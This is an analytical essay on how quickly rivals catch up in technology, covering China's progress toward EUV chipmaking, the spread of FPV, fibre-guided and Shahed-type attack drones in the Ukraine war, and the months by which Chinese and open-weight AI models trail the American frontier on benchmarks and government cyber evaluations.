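
SMIC has continued to advance with DUV machines by using multiple patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that SMIC had made this way, using a 7-nanometre-class process. TSMC had made the first phone processors of that class in 2018, also without EUV, so SMIC was five years behind.

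By late 2025 SMIC had a denser process, N+3, which it used for Huawei's Kirin 9030. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026) summarises a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process of 2020, which uses EUV for a few layers, has 107.7 million, so the lag in density was still about five years. But TSMC also introduced its 5-nanometre process in 2020, with EUV for many more layers and a density of about 138 million. UDN's *華為麒麟9030 Pro藏不住了！拆解確認中芯N+3 網熱議台積差距* reports that a teardown by another firm, TechInsights, found N+3 still behind the 5-nanometre process. SMIC's lag in matching that process already exceeds six years.

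SMIC compares better on the spacing of its finest wires. They are packed more closely than those in Intel's newest process, at 32.5 nanometres from one wire to the next against 36 (Shilov 2026, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*). Intel chose the wider spacing because it had moved the power supply to the back of the chip, and its transistors are much denser than SMIC's. SMIC's spacing is impressive for DUV, but expensive. A single exposure can manage a spacing of about 86 nanometres, twice the line width given earlier, and splitting the pattern in two brings that down to 43. SMIC therefore had to split the pattern in four, and Huxiu notes that the resulting grooves have visibly sloping walls.

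Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper than four. Errors also accumulate with each exposure. If each exposure spoils one chip in a hundred and a design has ten critical layers, about 90 per cent of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, and about 67 per cent with four. Mack doubts that 3-nanometre or 2-nanometre chips could be economic without EUV.

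The American memory maker Micron was free to buy EUV machines but competed for years using only DUV against rivals that used EUV. It then bought EUV for its newest generation of chips. Memory chips are also easier to make than SMIC's processors because their structures repeat.

Huawei's alternative is to stack chips. Its Kirin 9050 Pro of October 2026 has two stacked chips of about 121 square millimetres each. *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) reports that the upper chip holds memory and probably comes from SMIC's older process. Huawei uses the processor only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that few of the stacks work.

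How far China lags depends on the measure. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites SemiAnalysis's judgement that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like a flagship Android phone of three years earlier. The chip compares worse on power consumption. The teardown found that a small Apple core, designed to save energy, did 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's largest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Power consumption affects how much computing is available to Chinese AI firms, because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run.

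### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that it generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team had failed to make the prototype compact and enlarged it to get more power.

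The team included former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, who worked under false names. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Since 2019, China had offered experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera filmed each desk. Other parts came from old ASML machines bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity.

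The project's main weakness was optics, where it had no equivalent of Zeiss. This would be expected if tacit knowledge moves with people, because the recruits Reuters describes came from ASML, which buys its mirrors from Zeiss. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his new team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

Little public evidence has appeared since then. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment, but he gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). At about the same time Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, exhibited an EUV light source without switching it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous running, but nobody outside it has verified either figure.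 ASML measures power further along the light's path, after some has been lost, so Langdao's output may be lower when measured the same way.

### 2028, 2030 or after 2036

Reuters' two sources said that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that 2030 was more realistic. In UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, Langdao's staff say they expect to need three to five years to mass-produce even a low-power source, and ask the public for patience. Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, gives the most sceptical view, reporting that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

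| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Date | Years after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government goal | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | 9 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | 11 |
| Langdao Silex | Low-power light source in production | 2029 to 2031 | Not comparable |
| Experts cited by Jo | Viable machine | After 2036 | More than 17 |

These dates disagree less than they seem to, because making a working chip on a prototype is a much lower standard than building a machine that runs day and night in a factory. ASML's date of 2019 refers to commercial chips, and its own prototype was 18 years old by then.

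China should be faster than that, since it knows which approach worked. As a rough guide, the light source in ASML's machines produced 11 watts in 2012, and the machines were making commercial chips seven years later. If Langdao's claim is accurate and China progresses at the same speed from there, it would make commercial chips in 2033. The Shenzhen project may be ahead of Langdao, though the power of its light source is unknown. But it also needs the mirrors, so production in quantity before the early 2030s looks unlikely, while a few test chips by 2030 seem quite possible.

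The people making these estimates have interests too. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may be advertising prototypes to persuade the United States that controls are futile. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn recalled an earlier Chinese announcement of a DUV machine, but he had not heard of any factory using it for mass production. Kwang and Lee report that China is now said to be mass-producing DUV machines with a water layer, about twenty years after ASML.

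China has not yet caught up in EUV. As of November 2026, the catch-up time has reached more than seven years counting from the first commercial chips, or about sixteen counting from the first pre-production machine. In 2023 ASML began shipping a machine with an NA of 0.55, which prints finer lines, so a Chinese machine in 2030 would match a product that ASML's customers had already started to replace.

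### Have the controls lengthened the lead?

People inside the Chinese project told Reuters that export controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. This is good evidence because the Chinese side has the most reason to call the controls useless. Langdao's staff also blame import restrictions for their trouble with the last 10 per cent of their components, which Chinese firms can make, but less reliably. Without the controls, SMIC would probably have had EUV machines by about 2020.

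The opposite view is that the controls are helping to create a future rival to ASML. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, as warning that a further American ban would speed up Chinese development. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so he has a reason to oppose the ban. The dates give his argument some independent support. China's recruitment drive began in 2019, the year the Netherlands refused the EUV sale and the United States restricted trade with Huawei. Langdao has raised money three times since October 2025, and HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* lists an investment firm linked to SMIC among Langdao's backers.

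But China wanted its own chip industry long before that. It had a state-backed lithography company by 2002, and its 2015 industrial plan made chips a priority. The controls brought Chinese toolmakers more customers. Chipmakers have little use for an inferior Chinese machine while they can buy from ASML, but once they can't, they will put up with its faults and help to correct them. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who agrees that the controls slowed China in the short term, told Kwang and Lee that state funding also frees Chinese firms from having to earn a return.

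Both views can be right, because they concern different intervals. The controls have clearly lengthened China's adoption lag, which would have been a year or two if SMIC had received its machine. They may have shortened the catch-up time, because China might not have tried so hard to build EUV machines if it could have bought them. But buying them could also have helped China learn to build its own. Japan learned to build battleships by buying them first, and a complete EUV machine in Shanghai would have given Chinese engineers something to study and years of practice in running it.

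For military purposes, the adoption lag matters more at present, because a state needs the chips regardless of who made the machines. The controls have worked by that measure, but they will have little effect once China can make its own machines.

American legislators now want to extend the ban to older equipment. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China or servicing those already there. IO+ puts China's purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at over $13 billion, so a sales ban would come after China had done much of its stockpiling. A servicing ban would have more effect, since without servicing the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026, citing its sovereignty and the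 economic risk to ASML.

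## Small attack drones in the war in Ukraine

Unlike an EUV machine, a small attack drone is simple enough for a soldier to assemble from hobby parts. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the two best-documented cases from the war, one side began using the other's new type of drone within months but needed a year or more to field it in comparable numbers. That is fast, though Germany also took only two years to respond to the British tank in the First World War. The United States needed more than three years to field a copy of a simple Iranian drone.

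### Drones that pilots fly by video

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Hobbyists race these drones, but with explosives attached, one becomes a cheap guided missile that can follow a moving vehicle or fly through a doorway. Defense Mirror's *Russia, Ukraine Increasingly Rely on FPV Drones for Close Combat* (2024) puts the price at about $400.

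Sources disagree on when soldiers first used small attack drones in the war. Euromaidan Press (2024), a Ukrainian news outlet, describes a Ukrainian strike in July 2022 as the beginning. Science at Risk's *The FPV war* puts the first combat use in August or September of that year, when soldiers who flew drones for sport attached munitions to them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, both sides started using them in late 2022. A Russian drone designer quoted in TASS's *Russian troops 'turn war on its head' by pioneering drone warfare era* claims that Russian troops first used them on 10 March 2022, but TASS is a state news agency and his date is months earlier than the others.

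If the Institute for the Study of War is right, there was hardly any lag in first use. The number of drones used is a better test than first use, because a few improvised drones had little effect on the war. Euromaidan Press' *Small drones, big impact* (2023) reports, using video evidence, that Ukraine used FPV drones at least three times as often as Russia in September 2023. But in Espreso's *Russia has been ahead of Ukraine in use of FPV drones*, an officer of a Ukrainian assault brigade says that Russia had been using more of them since that summer.

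Neither source is very reliable, since the video count misses unpublished attacks and one officer sees only part of the front. Counting from July 2022, Russia took about a year to match Ukraine's use by the officer's account, and more than 14 months by the video count. The American think tank CNAS agrees that Ukraine pioneered these attacks, and writes that Russia quickly copied them.

### Guidance through optical fibre

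Both armies tried to stop FPV drones by jamming their radio links. A fibre-guided drone has no radio link to jam. As it flies, it unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. The drone can also fly behind hills and into buildings, where a radio signal might fail. But the fibre's spool makes the drone slower and easier to shoot down, and fibre glinting in the sun can lead the enemy to the pilot. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) compares the drone to the American TOW anti-tank missile of the Cold War, which trailed a wire, so the principle was already known.

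Russia had usually copied Ukrainian drones, but it was ahead with drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Soldiers had occasionally tried fibre guidance in 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, and CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* says Russia started using it in spring 2024. A volunteer project founded by the Russian political scientist Aleksey Chadaev made the first model to reach the front in quantity. It appeared in August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just entered.

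Kyiv Independent and Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) give these dates for Ukraine's response:

| Date | Event | Months after August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ukraine's drone forces unveil a fibre spool made in Ukraine | 6 |
| March 2025 | A drone commander estimates that one in ten Ukrainian drone units use fibre effectively | 7 |
| July 2025 | More than 30 Ukrainian firms make fibre-guided drones | 11 |
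| January 2026 | Ukraine's commander-in-chief says it is still "catching up" | 17 |

Ukraine therefore took about six months to field its own version, or about ten months counting from spring 2024. By its commander's account, it had not fully caught up after 17 months. Part of the delay was a choice, since according to CEPA, Ukraine at first saw no need for these drones and changed its mind as jamming became more effective.

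Russia's lead was short but valuable. A Ukrainian medic who served in Kursk told the Kyiv Independent that fibre-guided drones watched every supply route and that logistics "just collapsed". Russia retook most of the region by March 2025. It also had North Korean troops and accepted heavy casualties, so it is impossible to say how much the drones contributed.

### How long a new method keeps working

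The best evidence on how quickly such advantages disappear comes from RUSI, the British think tank. In *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling (2024) conclude that armed forces must update a drone's software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks because the enemy keeps improving its countermeasures. They inspected Russian and Iranian drones, observed drones in combat in Ukraine, and interviewed manufacturers, operators and troops who try to stop drone attacks. Secrecy prevented them from attributing much of this evidence, so outsiders cannot check how they arrived at the six-to-12-week range.

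The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) says that new battlefield technologies lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. But it gives no source or method for these figures, and its estimate for 2024 is longer than the one Bronk and Watling published that April. The cycle may well have shortened, but these figures are weak evidence of how much.

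The six to 12 weeks are not a catch-up time, because the enemy can adjust its jammers to a new radio frequency without building a similar drone. Bronk and Watling note that the airframe stays the same through these updates. Fibre-guided drones kept their advantage for much longer because jammers could not stop them. In spring 2025 soldiers could still only shoot them down or obstruct them, for example by hanging nets over roads.

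Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* gives an estimate closer to a catch-up time, with Russian changes following Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. That lag is plausible for small changes, but Russia needed a year or more to match Ukraine's use of FPV drones.

### Why drones change so quickly

Much of the speed comes from dual-use industry. FPV drone makers rely on civilian parts, many of them Chinese. Chinese firms sell to both sides, so neither can count on cutting the other off from a component the way the Dutch government cut China off from EUV machines. Civilian electronics also go into more advanced weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone uses a small computer from the American firm Nvidia to recognise targets.

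Small attack drones are cheap to experiment with. A hundred failed FPV drones cost about $40,000, and no crew dies when they crash. Developers can print airframes and combine standard parts in new ways, although Bronk and Watling warn that this makes drones less reliable and less safe.

Each side also learns quickly what the other has built. Ukrainian forces had brought down one of Russia's new fibre-guided drones by September 2024, a month after they appeared. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that Russia assessed Ukraine's new interceptor drones partly from social media videos and soon had drones that could evade the interceptors.

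Developers get feedback from their own side just as fast. Ukraine's Azov Brigade prepares drones in a village house in the Donetsk region and works closely with manufacturers. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so a firm that makes poor drones should soon lose customers to its many competitors. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) counts 41 new Ukrainian aircraft companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025, and attributes almost all of the growth to drones.

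These causes are hard to separate from the war itself. An army under daily attack will accept unreliable weapons and skip procedures it would insist on in peacetime. Bronk and Watling argue that NATO countries' rules raise costs and slow development so much that those countries cannot use drones effectively. Even Ukrainian officials can be slow. A volunteer organisation there told The Strategist that it waited nine months for them to certify a mobile drone repair workshop. The American copy of an Iranian drone gives some idea of how fast drones spread when a country has the civilian parts but is not fighting for survival.

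### The Shahed-136 and its American copy

The Iranian Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven aircraft about 3.5 metres long that flies to a preset target and explodes. *Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025) puts its cost at about $20,000 to $50,000, so an attacker can afford to send large numbers against expensive air defences. American investigators concluded that an Iranian drone of this type hit a tanker off Oman in July 2021.

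Russia began using Iranian attack drones on a large scale in autumn 2022 and still depended heavily on them a year later (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2023). In 2023 a factory at Yelabuga, in central Russia, began assembling the Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran, under an agreement with Iran, at first from Iranian kits. Russian engineers have since added antennas that resist jamming, a heavier warhead and, in one variant, a jet engine. Russia had a short adoption lag because it bought the drone first and then learned to make and improve it, much as Japan had done with British warships.

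The United States is far ahead of Iran in most military technology, but it copied the drone too. It had captured a damaged Shahed "a few years ago", according to SOFX's *CENTCOM Deploys First One-Way Drone Squadron to Middle East*. The Arizona firm SpektreWorks developed the copy, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). CENTCOM, the American military command for the region, announced the first squadron on 3 December 2025 in a press release, *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The United States confirmed the first combat use on 28 February 2026, in strikes against Iran (Simkins 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*).

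| Clock starts | Months until the squadron's announcement |
|---|---|
| July 2021: attack on the tanker | 53 |
| Autumn 2022: Russia's large-scale use in Ukraine | About 39 |
| 2025: US defence secretary orders faster purchases of cheap drones | 4 |

The last figure makes the copying look faster than it was. SpektreWorks also sells a practice target that closely resembles the Shahed, so much of the engineering was probably done before the order. The other two figures give a catch-up time of three to four and a half years, about as long as the Soviet Union took to copy the atomic bomb. The United States already had expensive missiles and aircraft that could do the job, and it seems to have wanted a cheap alternative only after watching Russia use one. The difficulty of building the drone cannot explain such a delay. Prussia's rivals had been similarly slow to adopt breech-loading rifles.

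LUCAS is only a partial copy of the Shahed. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* puts its range at about 800 kilometres and its price at $10,000 to $55,000. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg puts the Shahed's range at 2,400 kilometres, but says that operators can redirect LUCAS by satellite in flight, but not the Shahed. NV's *U.S. deploys its own Shahed drone derivative* reports that the design started from the smaller Shahed-131 and borrows only part of its structure. If catching up means matching the Shahed-136's range, the United States has not done so, though it may not want to.

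Iran had much less success copying an American drone, the stealthy RQ-170 Sentinel reconnaissance aircraft, which it obtained after one came down there in 2011. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, find no evidence that Iran reproduced anything but the frame, and the model it displayed lacked landing gear. Both countries had a captured drone to copy, but the Shahed was much simpler than the Sentinel, and the United States had far more industry.

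### Armed groups

Small armed drones spread to groups without a state or an arms industry, in some cases before the war in Ukraine. In October 2016 the jihadist group Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq with a drone carrying hidden explosives. Hamas dropped explosives from small drones on Israeli border posts in October 2023. In November 2024 the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used FPV drones in its attack on Aleppo, a little over two years after the Ukrainian strike of July 2022.

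Iranian-backed militias across the Middle East have also used the Shahed-136 extensively, according to the Jerusalem Post. In January 2024 one of these militias killed three American soldiers in Jordan with an attack drone. These groups mostly received their long-range drones or the main components from Iran, so their cases measure adoption lags. By contrast, a group can build FPV drones itself from parts bought on the open market.

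### Large armed drones

Hariri and Wingender date the first armed drone to 1995, when the United States introduced the Predator. That date is somewhat early, because the Predator began as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft and did not fire missiles in combat until 2001. China was exporting comparable drones by the early 2010s, which suggests a catch-up time of roughly a decade.

The Australian Army Research Centre counts three countries with armed drones in 2010, more than 40 by 2024, and 118 in its latest figure. The number is very unlikely to have nearly tripled in about two years, so the latest count probably uses a broader definition that includes smaller drones. If so, fewer than half of the world's roughly 195 states have large armed drones, three decades after the Predator appeared.

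In a 2016 article, the Gillis argued that the need for supporting systems would limit the spread of drone warfare. They explained in a later summary that drones in a conventional war depend on a network of ships, aircraft, satellites, ground stations and skilled staff, which performs only as well as its weakest part. A country that buys or copies the aircraft therefore gains little without the rest of the network.

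Ukraine's experience with the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 fits this argument. The independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2025) reports that Ukraine lost almost all of these drones in the first months of the war because Russia had so many air defences. Bronk and Watling say that the TB2 and the American Reaper work best in uncontested airspace. An air force that could first destroy the enemy's defences might have kept using the same aircraft for much longer.

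| | FPV drone | Shahed type | Large armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $400 | $10,000 to $55,000 | Usually millions of dollars |
| Built to return | No | No | Yes |
| Main support | Pilot with goggles, radio or fibre link | Launcher and route planning | Airfield, ground station, long-range data link, maintenance crews |

The low price matters partly because an army can afford to lose the drone. Designers of an expendable drone can leave out landing gear, backup systems and expensive sensors, which avoids much of the complexity that the Gillis describe in fighter aircraft. Leaving these out also limits what the drone can do. Bronk and Watling complain that writers often credit a quadcopter costing about $2,500 with abilities that are unlikely to be possible for less than about $80,000.

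Small drones also need some organisational support. According to Bronk and Watling, they depend on trained crews, careful flight planning and information about the weather, jamming and air defences, and they work best alongside artillery. The Gillis' argument therefore applies to small drones too, but mainly to using them well. Islamic State could kill with a small drone without any of this support, but it could not have stopped an army's supplies as Russia did in Kursk.

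### Copying a design and producing it in quantity

Two sides with the same drone design can still differ greatly in how many they produce. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026) argues that a technology gives an advantage only when a force fields it with sufficient scale and competence. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition is now in scaling up production.

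Russia has done this with the Shahed. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in September 2025 that Russia could make up to 2,700 a month, and in March 2026 FlightGlobal put the Yelabuga factory's output at up to 5,500 a month. At that rate, the factory makes 600 drones in about three days, which is as many as the number of American PAC-3 air defence missiles delivered in a year. The United States was still experimenting with how to make its LUCAS drones in November 2026, when the robotics company Machina received a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build them at remote locations (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

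Ukraine has a similar problem with fibre guidance. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the country's National Security and Defense Council, claims that Ukraine can make more than 8 million FPV drones of all kinds a year. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Ukraine approved more than 80 fibre-guided designs within months, including one with a range of about 40 kilometres, and that it leads in some respects.

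Production figures don't clearly show whether Russia makes more fibre-guided drones than Ukraine. A Russian manufacturer claims that Russia makes up to 50,000 a month, while Ukraine's former defence minister said in January 2026 that the army had received 352,000 since the previous July, or nearly 60,000 a month. Both had reason to exaggerate. Ukrainian soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that they were short of reliable drones, and one crew had to drive back under fire to exchange a defective delivery.

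The main difficulty was winding the spools. Russia orders pre-wound spools from China and adapts its drones to fit them. Ukrainian firms can buy Chinese spools too, but many wind their own, mostly on homemade machines, because they want to depend less on a country friendly to Russia. A kink or uneven tension can ruin the fibre, and a brief power cut can spoil a whole batch.

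## Frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given date. Each is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing, so most developers keep the file private and sell access over the internet. Rivals therefore have to train their own models. Recently, American firms have typically matched one another's best models in less than two months, while Chinese developers have taken about six to eight months to match the best American models. Both figures come from tests of released models, and the main errors in such tests probably make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is.

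"The gap" in AI can mean the gap between leading American firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between American and Chinese developers, or between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The last two overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but only partly. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model of May 2026 by one index, is closed, and OpenAI and Meta have both published open-weight models.

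### How long an American firm stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Another 17 models held the top place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

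A firm can lead for longer than any one of its models, because the next leading model is often its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI kept the lead for 194 days in all, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. GPT-5 led for 61 days before losing first place to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which scored only half a point higher. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, although its scores are uncertain by several points.

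A model's catch-up time should run until the first rival firm matches it. The table gives these times, calculated from Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, for the main models that took first place between August 2025 and April 2026. A rival counts as matching a model if its own model scores no more than one point lower.

| Leading model | Released | First match by another firm | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
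| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Same day | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 84 |
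| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 47 |

The median is again about seven weeks. But no firm could have designed, trained and tested a model in the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI must have been working on its model well before Google's appeared. These intervals mostly measure how far apart parallel projects finished. Similarly, Germany was designing its own all-big-gun battleship before Britain had built Dreadnought.

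The order of the firms also depends on the index. The model-ranking company Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ranked Meta third among developers.

### How to turn test scores into months

Measuring a lag takes two steps. An evaluator first puts all the models on one scale, then converts the distance between them into time.

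The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, borrows its scale from the statistics of school examinations. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then stretches the scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That difference of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher, so DeepSeek's model would have about a 7 per cent chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

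For the second step, one can look up when the leader first had the follower's present score. If the frontier rises steadily, a simple formula gives the same answer:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

A follower 5 points behind on an index whose frontier rises 15 points a year is 12 × 5 / 15 = 4 months behind. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026. At 16 points a year, that is a lag of six months.

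The four months in their title come from a more lenient rule. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, each matching what the leader had four months earlier. The follower is four months behind on each release day but almost eight months behind just before the next one, so its average lag is six months. Government evaluators usually count from release dates, whereas Edwards and Emberson averaged over every day. A four-month lag can therefore mean a faster follower when it is a daily average than when it is counted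 from release dates.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's parameters creates a danger of cyber attack, because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber attack.

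AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks of novice to expert difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's model was five months behind. In 2025, AISI had found open-weight models six to ten months behind.

In a longer test, a model must attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber attack even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, and AISI's headline range does not include this lag. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has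 few of them and because a model may fail there through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

General tests give similar lags. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. That lag is also a release-day figure. Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, was then nine points higher on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for that test, so it may be a better guide to unfamiliar tasks.

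### Chinese models

Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores also give catch-up times for later models, again allowing a difference of one point:

| American model | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
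| o3 | April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None by mid-June 2026 | | Unfinished |

CAISI reached almost the same figure by its own method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber attack, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. In cyber attack alone, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI had, which made the lag only four months.

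Developers' own results suggest much shorter lags. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek wrote in the text of its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

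The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese firm Moonshot in July 2026 started a bigger dispute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 had come out five weeks before K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model overturned the usual view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

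The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, though only on cyber attack. In their preliminary results, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. These results disprove any general claim that Kimi K3 had caught up, but they do not show how far behind it was in writing, mathematics or ordinary programming.

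ABC Color's *China acelera en IA y reduce a 3% la distancia* (2026) puts the gap at 3 per cent, based on figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. On the benchmark LiveBench, the best Chinese model was 15 per cent behind at the start of 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after September, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Claude Fable 5.1.

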